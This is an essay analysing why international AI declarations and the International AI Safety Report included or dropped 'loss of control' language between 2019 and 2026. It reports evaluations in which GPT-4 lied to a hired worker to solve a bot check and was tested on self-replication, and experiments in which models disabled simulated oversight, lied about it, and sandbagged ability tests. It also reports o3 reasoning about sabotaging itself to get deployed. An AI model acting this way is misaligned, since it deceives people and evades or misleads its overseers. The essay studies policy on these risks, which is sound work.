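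Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and pass work to copies of itself, to test whether such a system, given a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the results in its system card, a document on the model's risks. ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at this, and OpenAI called the risk "speculative", though possible with more advanced systems.

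In one of the tests, GPT-4 got a worker on an online jobs site to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. This was deception, but it served a task that the testers had set, and nobody was trying to stop the model. ARC's tests were also preliminary, because ARC could not train the model further for the tasks and never had the version that OpenAI released. The tests couldn't prove that GPT-4 was safe, but they also gave governments no example of a system escaping control.

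The ministers at Seoul went further beyond the evidence when they named "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a possible source of severe risk in May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o that same month. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model failed all 100 of its attempts at tasks of this kind, although it completed some of the steps.

Defenders of the capability explanation can reasonably reply that governments are supposed to write about risks before they happen, and that they had good reason to expect more after the horizon went from two seconds to four minutes in four years. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 suggest that the ministers were right to worry. But this reply changes the explanation, because governments would then have acted on what they expected models to do later, and expectations depend on who interprets the evidence as well as on the evidence.

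The timing of the British government's actions supports the same conclusion. It published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release and four months after ChatGPT's. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government put growth ahead of emerging risks in the paper and called specific regulation of such models "premature". By June it was planning a summit on AI safety. No company had released a clearly stronger model in between, although two open letters about the dangers of AI had appeared.

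### Three versions of the capability explanation

"Better models caused the change" can mean at least three different things, and they make different predictions.

In the simplest version of this argument, the wording of official texts depends directly on model capability, so they should mention loss of control more often and more specifically as models improve. The texts of February 2025 and February 2026 rule this version out.

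A more plausible version is that the wording follows capability as officials perceive it. Texts should then change after events that officials notice, such as a popular product or a public failure, but not after technical progress they don't see. ChatGPT is good evidence for this. OpenAI built it on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which developers had been using since March 2022 and which had a time horizon of about 36 seconds. That model was only a modest advance on what developers already had, but far more people noticed ChatGPT.

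This version can account for 2025 and early 2026 only if officials became less worried while the models got stronger. That could have happened, since many people probably found chatbots less frightening than in 2023 after using them at work for two years without a disaster. But the evidence has to come from speeches, briefing papers or interviews, because if the only sign that officials were less worried is that they stopped writing about loss of control, the explanation fits any text.

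The last version of the argument is that governments leave loss of control out of their texts until models reach a threshold of capability, and then put it in. This could explain why steady progress before 2022 had so little effect. But it is hard to say where the threshold lies. If it was the general ability of GPT-4, models had passed it by March 2023 and never fell back below it, so the language should have stayed. If it was a system getting out of its developers' control, the language should not have appeared until 2026, but the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement included it before then.

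Models may have had to pass some threshold of capability before 28 countries would write about misalignment together, even if passing it wasn't enough on its own. A single government probably didn't need to wait for that threshold. Britain published its *National AI Strategy* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when the leading language model was GPT-3, with a time horizon of nine seconds. Most of the strategy concerned growth, skills and bias, but near the end the government said it took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".

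## The case that new expert groups caused the change

Britain's 2021 national AI strategy mentioned "non-aligned" AI. Somebody in the government had to know the term, and few people outside a small research field did. The expert-group explanation builds on facts like this one and predicts that loss of control will enter official texts after such people arrive, in words close to theirs, and stay for as long as they do.

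### One seat in 52

The European Commission chose the AI HLEG's 52 members from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies, or 26 including the industry's lobbying associations, and only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that industry dominated the group and played down the risks of AI.

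Company seats alone don't explain the silence on loss of control, since heads of AI companies also signed public warnings in 2023. But most of the companies in the 2018 group used AI without building the most advanced models. VentureBeat's list includes the insurer AXA, the bank Santander and the drug maker Bayer. The group also had technical knowledge. One member, Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT.

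The group also included someone who took extreme risks seriously. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and funds other organisations that work on catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*. He was one of the group's 52 members, and two CSER researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, advised it, according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*.

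Some members knew about the problem, so a total lack of awareness cannot explain its omission. A better explanation is that too few members cared about it to overcome determined opposition. A passage on long-term risks shrank to a footnote before publication.

The OECD's expert group of the same period was more official in character. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired it, and the OECD lists its members by national delegation, including a counsellor from Australia's embassy in Belgium. Officials like these are good at finding wording their governments can accept, but they have less reason to raise a risk their governments haven't asked about.

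### The people Britain brought in

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million AI Foundation Model Taskforce, as Computer Weekly reported. Its first purpose was largely economic. According to Ritchie and colleagues, ministers wanted Britain to have its own AI capabilities and businesses to adopt reliable models. In June they turned the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, in charge. He had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

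Hogarth found one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, among the science ministry's roughly 1,500 civil servants. Rajkumar had interrupted a PhD to join in April. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published a progress report on 7 September, the day it took that name. After eleven weeks, its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. Some came from DeepMind and Microsoft, others from small AI safety non-profits such as Redwood Research.

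The taskforce also named seven people to an advisory board. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers. Christiano had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded ARC, the non-profit that tested GPT-4. Three members came from national security, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, was appointed to represent people who would use AI in their work. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, co-founder of an investment firm and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. Ritchie and colleagues say Clifford led the summit preparations, so the taskforce's advisers had direct contact with the organisers.

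Tallinn had held one of the 52 seats on the AI HLEG. People with similar concerns led the British taskforce, sat on its board and did much of its research, and they did not need the agreement of an insurer or a lobbyist.

Some of the experts' vocabulary later appeared in a summit text. In its September report, the taskforce announced a partnership with ARC Evals, ARC's testing team, which had assessed models for "autonomous replication and adaptation". Eight months later, ministers at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-chaired, used exactly that phrase. Diplomats are unlikely to have come up with it unaided, and we would expect such borrowing if expert groups caused the change. But the phrase could have come from other sources, since AI companies were by then testing their own models for the same ability and several delegations could have known the term.

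The dates also make it unclear whether the new experts changed the government's view or were appointed because it had already changed. Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, the same month the government appointed Hogarth. Hogarth had criticised the AI race, so the government was probably already worried when it chose him to run its taskforce. His team may explain what Britain brought to Bletchley, but it hardly explains why Britain wanted a summit. Rajkumar, who arrived two months earlier, may be an exception. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety.

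### A panel that came too late for Bletchley

The largest of the new expert groups produces the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of research on advanced AI. Governments at Bletchley agreed to support the report on 2 November 2023. They had agreed on the declaration the day before, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government did not publish the names of the report's advisory panel until 1 February 2024.

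The panel therefore fails the simplest hoop test, because governments had agreed the declaration before the panel existed. If anything, the declaration influenced the panel, since the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) presents the project as a way of carrying out a commitment in the declaration. This doesn't rule out the panel's chair, Bengio, as a cause. The taskforce had named him to its advisory board eight weeks before Britain made him chair.

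### The chair has the last word

The writers were to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, without doing new research or recommending policies. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, which give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Each participating government nominates one member of an advisory panel, which meets at least twice during the work on each edition and comments on drafts. British civil servants provide the secretariat, and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal, later began helping them.

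When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for consensus. If they can't find it, the chair decides. Members who still object when they see the near-final version may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The UK government said best practice at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, among others, had inspired these principles. But governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, and no government has that power over Bengio's report.

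The AI HLEG's consensus rule also allowed a firm minority to keep a subject out, whereas under Bengio's rules such a minority can add a footnote but can't block the subject. That makes it hard to say how much of the difference between 2019 and 2024 is due to who the members were. If a chair worried about loss of control had had the final say, the AI HLEG's 52 members might well have published a chapter on it, with a dissent from the sceptics.

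The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Its 75 expert contributors included nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors and added a nominee from the OECD. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100.

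The governments nominated both academics and officials. China chose Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States chose Saif Khan of its Commerce Department. The 2026 list has the same countries as before except the United States.

### What each edition says about loss of control

All three editions have a section on loss of control. It takes up about three pages in the interim report, ten in the first full report and eight in the second, and never more than 6% of the main text.

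| Edition | Meaning of loss of control | Likelihood | Evidence | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are plainly doing harm | "Debated among researchers" | A possible result of future advances; current systems are too limited | A page headed "Differing views", besides disagreement in the text |
| First full report, January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it | Experts' opinions range from implausible to likely | Modest progress towards the abilities that such systems would need | Disagreement in the text; no separate section |
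| Second report, February 2026 | The same, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain | Some experts find it implausible, others likely enough to deserve attention | Laboratory experiments on deception, evasion of oversight and awareness of tests | Disagreement in the text; no separate section |

The definition of loss of control became narrower in the 2026 edition, which concentrates on the "active" kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine people's control. It leaves aside the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer do without it. The section would not cover, for example, a system that runs so much of a country's payments that nobody dares to switch it off.

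The evidence changed most. According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control requires that a system can undermine control, tends to use that capability harmfully, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. On capability, they report experiments in which some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 produced reasoning that included the question of whether to "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed".

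When discussing the tendency to misuse such capabilities, the writers explain misalignment much as researchers who study it do. A developer may give a system a goal that only roughly matches the intended one, as the electricity company did when it scored its repair scheduler on open fault reports. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. For instance, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

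The 2026 writers also present opposing evidence. Agents lost track of long tasks. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and a system would have to rent them to copy itself and keep running. When models misbehaved in the laboratory, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The writers conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, but they used only evidence from before December 2025, so they could not consider the incidents of 2026.

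### Did the text follow the evidence or the authors?

Bengio chaired every edition, so the series is a rough test of whether the chair's opinions decide the text. He had told the US Senate in 2023 that human-level AI might be only a few years away. The first edition was less alarming than one would expect if it had simply repeated his opinions. The judgement on current systems hardly changed in two years, while the number of experiments behind the discussion grew greatly.

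New results did enter the reports quickly. Work on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced o3 before publication. Bengio added a signed note explaining that o3 had passed a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach. He listed loss of control among the risks that the results might affect, but added that nobody yet had evidence of o3's real-world effects. In October 2025, in the first of the short updates between full editions, he wrote that step-by-step reasoning and longer autonomous work were creating new challenges for the oversight of AI systems (Bengio 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

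The comparison is complicated by a change in who wrote the report. The 2026 edition credits 33 people other than the chair as writers or chapter leads, and 13 of them had been in the previous writing group. The newcomers include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Someone from Apollo is more likely than most to know about such experiments and think them important. But new authors can't be the whole reason for the new evidence, because nobody could have cited the tests of o3 in May 2024, before OpenAI had announced the model.

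The lack of a "Differing views" page in the later editions is harder to interpret. Panel members may have had fewer objections, got the changes they wanted, or decided that a footnote wasn't worth the effort.

### Whether Britain settled the framing in advance

Critics have focused on the report's design. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, praised how much it achieved in a short time but pointed to its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short first mandate. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the first full report deals mainly with technical ways of reducing risk, and argues that a reliable system is not necessarily safe.

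One can argue that Britain settled the framing when it chose Bengio. The mandate was about frontier AI, so loss of control was bound to come up. As chair, Bengio picked the writers, and the scientific lead of the first two editions, Sören Mindermann, worked at Bengio's institute. In 2026 the writers narrowed the scope again and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly because a new United Nations panel was to cover AI's wider effects. That cut the list from thirteen risks to eight, but loss of control stayed on it. One possible remedy they mention for misalignment is AI systems that predict but don't act, which is the approach of LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded.

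Bengio's defenders can answer that governments with very different views nominated the panel. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio, the chair, also pointed to 26 senior advisers with a wide diversity of views. They included Stuart Russell, who has warned about uncontrollable AI for years, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such warnings. Some panel members consulted more widely at home. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described the role as a conduit to the country's AI experts (Silicon Republic, *'The stakes are high'*, 2025). According to the UK government (2025), the participating countries agreed after the first full edition that Britain should keep running the secretariat, and Bengio stayed on as chair for 2025.

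This answer is only half convincing. The panel could comment but not decide, so governments had a chance to object, and few seem to have objected strongly, but this doesn't show that an objection would have changed anything. The choice of chair and the mandate probably guaranteed a section on loss of control, but not what it would conclude. The writers repeatedly found that current systems can't yet cause loss of control, which is not what one would expect from a group that had already decided to frighten people.

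### The same experts, different declarations

The expert-group explanation is weakest after 2024. The UK government published the first full report on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Britain's technology secretary signed a foreword calling for action to "collectively master the risks of AI". But the Paris statement contained nothing on control.

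The same thing happened more plainly a year later. The second report came out the same month as the New Delhi summit, with a foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and recommended thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi Declaration did not include the words "safety" or "risk".

Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the expert panel kept the same chair and nearly all the same countries. Its report still had a section on loss of control, but the governments' declarations no longer mentioned it. If the panel's advice had determined what the declarations said, the language should have survived, because the panel was still giving that advice and had more evidence for it. The influence of new expert groups is a much better explanation for texts that experts write themselves.

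Defenders of this explanation can reply that the experts who matter are the host's own advisers. Clifford and Hogarth worked for Britain, while France and India relied on other people. That may be right, but it weakens their case considerably, because a host can choose advisers who share its aims. To show that experts change a government's wording, rather than help it say what it already wants, defenders would need an adviser who arrived before the government changed its mind and then helped to change it. Rajkumar comes closest, having joined the ministry the month after its white paper had called specific regulation of such models premature. Rajkumar's memos from that spring would be better evidence than any list of panel members.

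## The case that advocacy caused the change

Experts outside government can influence what governments write by publishing open letters, briefing officials, or finding a donor to pay the salary of someone who works for a senator. All of this happened in 2023, and people who think it worked disagree about who benefited. Some say worried researchers and charities persuaded governments that people might lose control of AI. Others say wealthy donors and AI companies drew governments' attention to a distant danger, either out of conviction or to avoid rules about present harms.

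### Two public statements and a briefing paper

The first big appeal was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for harm caused by AI.

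The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng, whom China later nominated to Bengio's advisory panel. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says it wanted to stop only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not AI research in general.

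On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. They didn't ask for any law, audit or pause. The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", meaning the range of ideas that a politician can discuss without looking foolish.

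Other advocates worked more quietly. According to TIME, Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, spent much of her time before the Bletchley summit advising UK officials. In August 2023 she and four co-authors wrote *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023), a guide for British policymakers. It names four risks that arise while developers are building a system: privacy, security, environmental damage, and "dangerous capabilities and misalignment". It says nobody knows how to ensure that a system will follow its designer's exact intentions, and gives the hypothetical example of a medical system that searches for drugs to prevent cancer and picks ones that also kill healthy cells. The guide recommends assessing systems before release, collecting reports of incidents, and keeping autonomous agents out of functions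 such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent.

The medical example is close to the problem of the power company's repair scheduler, much closer than anything in the two public statements. But one request in the pause letter bears directly on the 2019 lists. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to make AI "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Most of those properties would fit in the European or OECD framework, and the institute cited the OECD's safety principle as a precedent. Neither framework, however, asked for systems to be "aligned" or "loyal", and none of the seven joint texts of 2023 to 2026 added "aligned" to a list of properties.

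### Which phrases reached official texts

If advocates supplied the wording, some of their phrases should appear in official documents. The best match is in a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave to the European Parliament in September 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that she "literally echoed" the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". The phrase is distinctive, and she used it less than four months after the Center for AI Safety did, so borrowing is by far the most likely explanation.

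But a leader can give a speech without other governments' agreement. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reports that Rishi Sunak also spoke of "extinction" and of "losing control of AI completely" a week before the Bletchley summit. The summit's declaration, which 28 countries signed, refers instead to "serious, even catastrophic" harm. Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak had been pressing other countries to accept the words "catastrophic harm". Campaigners may have helped to persuade Sunak, but the known advocate for the word "catastrophic" was the host government.

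| Advocates' words | Nearest official words | How strong the match is |
|---|---|---|
| "risk of extinction from AI" (extinction statement, May 2023) | The same phrase, in von der Leyen's speech of September 2023 | Strong, but only for a speech |
| "loss of control of our civilization" (pause letter, March 2023) | "losing control of AI completely", in Sunak's speech of October 2023 | Weak, because the phrase is common |
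| "dangerous capabilities and misalignment" (think-tank guide, August 2023) | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", Bletchley; "misuse or misalignment", Seoul ministers | Weak, because researchers already used these terms |
| "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARC Evals, 2023) | The same phrase, Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Strong, though the phrase had several possible routes |
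| "aligned", as a property of AI systems (pause letter) | None | – |
| A six-month pause in training (pause letter) | None | – |

The extinction statement can't have supplied the Bletchley Declaration's wording on control, because it doesn't mention control or alignment. The think-tank guide by Janjeva and colleagues is a better candidate. It warned of "hard-to-predict" capabilities and unintended goals, and both ideas are in the declaration. However, the guide took them from published research that the British taskforce's staff also knew, so the declaration may have drawn on that research directly.

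Only one technical phrase clearly passed into a joint text, and it came from ARC Evals, a team of testers working with the British government. The two famous public statements had almost no visible effect on the wording of the declarations.

### Creating concern and supplying words

Advocates had suitable wording long before 2023. At a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, the Future of Life Institute and the researchers it had invited drew up 23 principles for AI. One was that highly autonomous systems should have goals that align with human values, which is very close to "goal alignment". The European drafters used the Asilomar principles as a source. Janjeva and colleagues trace AI researchers' fear of losing control back to 1972.

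The effect was small partly because few people had the job of explaining such ideas to officials. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience opened only in 2020. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French safety group CeSIA, puts the field of AI safety governance at about 45 non-technical organisations, most of them less than five years old. Advocates also had little to offer civil servants who were drafting documents. Janjeva and colleagues argue that the people developing AI have historically preferred to forecast risks and devise technical solutions rather than make policy proposals.

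Lack of demand probably mattered more. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes the release of ChatGPT as opening a "policy window", a short period when politicians want to act on a subject and look for ideas. Safety organisations saw the window and worked hard to use it. On this account, OpenAI's product created most of the concern, and the advocates told concerned officials what to worry about.

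The extinction statement may have both alarmed policymakers and given them cover. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, soon after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement. But the statement cannot have started the British government's concern. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* quotes the official account of Sunak's meeting with company heads a few days before the statement, which already referred to "existential threats". The statement more likely gave ministers cover, because a prime minister who talks about extinction sounds less odd after three Turing Award winners have signed a warning about it.

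Britain's 2021 AI strategy mentioned "non-aligned" AI near its end, though with little concern behind it. Advocates or sympathetic officials can apparently get a sentence like that into a national strategy on their own, but their efforts alone were not enough to get 28 governments to sign a text containing one.

### The case against donors and companies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Silicon Valley billionaires, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senator Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's work on AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that each of his three main allies had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, and that the fellow in another senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Critics of this advocacy feared that such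 people would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies now.

Politico's Laurie Clarke made a similar case about Downing Street in an article on how "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites that article in arguing that existential risk often eclipsed the material harms of corporate AI in 2023. The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, conducted its own investigation and blamed the summit's agenda on the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good (*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023)).

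The evidence consists of personal and financial ties. According to Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), two co-founders of DeepMind had invested in the company that Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, co-founded. Paul Christiano, a taskforce adviser, was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism. The government department responsible did not answer questions about how it handled conflicts of interest. These ties justify such questions, but they don't show that anyone changed the wording of an official text for a donor or an investor.

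Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the AI safety network's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities draw people into one community with shared values and methods, and that its members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sums up their concerns as heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a risk of uniform thinking, and outsized influence on policy for a fairly small group. If they are right, an official who hears the same warning from a think tank, a professor and a lab employee may be hearing one shared opinion rather than three independent ones. This would make advocacy more effective, but it would not mean that the warning was false.

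Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives found it useful to talk about future harm. Tobacco companies, by contrast, defended themselves by asking for more research into present harm. Kayser-Bril's reasons are that stories of machines wiping out civilisation make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggest that only the makers can control the machines. Kayser-Bril also points out that the executives who signed the pause letter did not pause. After von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, she praised voluntary rules that companies had helped to design.

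The company heads' choice of what to sign supports part of this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement, which required nothing of them. None of the three is on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories to the letter calling for a halt to their work. According to the AI Now Institute, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

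The argument is weaker on who started the concern. Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a non-profit published it, and many of the signatories were professors with no AI company to protect. Kayser-Bril also thinks it more likely that executives noticed a useful story and used it than that they planned it together. That is quite plausible, but it would mean the companies benefited from a concern that other people had held for years, so it can't explain where the concern came from.

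### What the accused reply

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowships, denies that its donors direct its work. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policies. Fellows worked on subjects as varied as Russian biotechnology and fairness audits of AI. Some fellows came from AI companies, and Zwetsloot said some former employees were among those companies' sharper critics.

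David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made new accusations against Open Philanthropy in 2025. A spokesperson for the organization told Fortune (2025) that much of its work supports scientific progress, and that concern about AI's risks is "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

Whittlestone doesn't fit the view that advocates of AI safety work for the industry. She told TIME that she was sceptical of companies' claims about AI's benefits and wanted governments to go beyond voluntary promises. She had also begun to worry that attention to extreme risks had "gone too far", and encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts in the summit. This doesn't rule out donor influence, since donors can choose people who already hold the opinions they favour, without instructing them.

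### Access and money

In Brussels, companies had far better access to officials than charities did. The CeSIA essay cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (ten with Google alone), 12 with civil society and one with academics. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on US federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Open Philanthropy spent almost $3 million on that year's class of fellows, about 4% as much, though the companies' total covers lobbying on all subjects.

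These figures count against the idea that charities won by outspending or outnumbering everyone else. They fit the industry version better, but they don't show what companies asked for in those meetings. A company that wants light regulation could talk about extinction or simply ask for light regulation. The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" without mentioning any risk, so companies evidently could get favorable wording in a text that didn't mention loss of control.

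Civil society had more access to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio thanks 19 civil society reviewers of the 2025 edition, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This access may have helped keep loss of control in the report, but the report's mandate and chair made its inclusion likely anyway.

### Pressure after 2023

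If advocacy decides the wording, references to loss of control should have faded in 2025 only if advocates had given up or lost ground. Advocates didn't give up, and according to the CeSIA essay, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Meanwhile, governments issued two summit declarations that didn't mention the subject.

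Advocates may have lost ground, however. Leicht wrote in December 2024, two months before the Paris summit, that the push for safety laws had created an organised and well-funded opposition. Some advocates had also cited the threat of AI-designed pathogens to make the danger vivid, and lost credibility when early evidence suggested that the immediate risk was small. The explanation still holds if the texts reflect the balance of pressure between advocates and opponents rather than the amount of advocacy alone. Testing it would then require measuring the opposition as well, which nobody has done for the Paris or New Delhi texts.

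The head of CeSIA offers a different defence, arguing that the pressure was never strong. Only about a fifth of the field's roughly 500 people talk to policymakers, by the essay's estimate, and many summit organisers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The essay also reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a 2026 United Nations consultation on AI, in which "cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The leaders' Call for Control followed in September, so its language did not come from widespread use of similar language in those submissions, although campaigners were also active around that month's UN General Assembly.

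Some advocates left the words out deliberately. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for international limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to another consultation. They named no specific risk in it because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign. Comparing phrases will miss some of advocates' influence, because those who most want a hearing may avoid the terms that would identify them.

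## The case that governments' interests decided the wording

The organisations that kept loss of control out of their joint submission were guessing at what officials would be willing to read. According to the government-interest explanation, those officials' wishes matter more than the strength of any argument. Experts, campaigners and companies suggest to governments how to describe the dangers of AI, and events such as the release of ChatGPT make some of these descriptions seem urgent. The host and the negotiating governments then keep the wording that suits them.

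Chatham House, a British foreign affairs think tank, similarly argues that a frightening event is not enough to produce effective governance. In its view, the outcome also depends on how people frame the incident, who has legitimate authority, whether governments already have channels for coordinating, and whether the main actors' incentives align.

Explaining the wording by governments' interests can easily become circular, because whether or not a declaration mentions loss of control, one can say that governments wanted it that way. Evidence of what a government wanted therefore has to come from outside the declaration, and preferably from before it.

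### What Britain wanted in 2023

Such evidence exists for the Bletchley summit. Nearly five months before it, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, told a technology industry audience that he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

Most of the speech was a pitch for investment. Sunak said that economic growth was one of his five priorities, counted 134 British "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) in ten years, and promised easier visas for skilled workers and a tax system that favoured investors. He made safety part of the same offer, saying that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He said his government was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give early or priority access to their models for safety research.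 Britain would also host a summit, which Sunak compared to the United Nations' climate conferences.

A government with this plan needed a declaration on a new subject. The European Union and the OECD had already covered bias, privacy and transparency, so a text about those alone would have given Britain little to lead on. No other government had claimed the problem of controlling frontier AI, and Britain had a leading AI company and a new team of specialists.

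None of this makes Sunak's concern insincere, since a politician can fear something and also see an advantage in it. In the same speech he mentioned that AI's pioneers were warning of "the most extreme risks of all". Stephenson Harwood's *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), a law firm's note written the following week, treats the speech as a further step away from putting innovation first. It adds that Sunak promised balanced regulation, which the government would develop with the leading AI companies.

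Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, gives ideas a larger role. The study examines how British policymakers changed their AI strategy after companies released well-known generative models in late 2022 and early 2023, with an emphasis on ideas such as how people describe a problem and whom they think it threatens. Cheung finds that policymakers were responding to a perceived crisis, in which people framed AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung also argues that the ability to set the digital policy agenda is becoming a distinct form of power.

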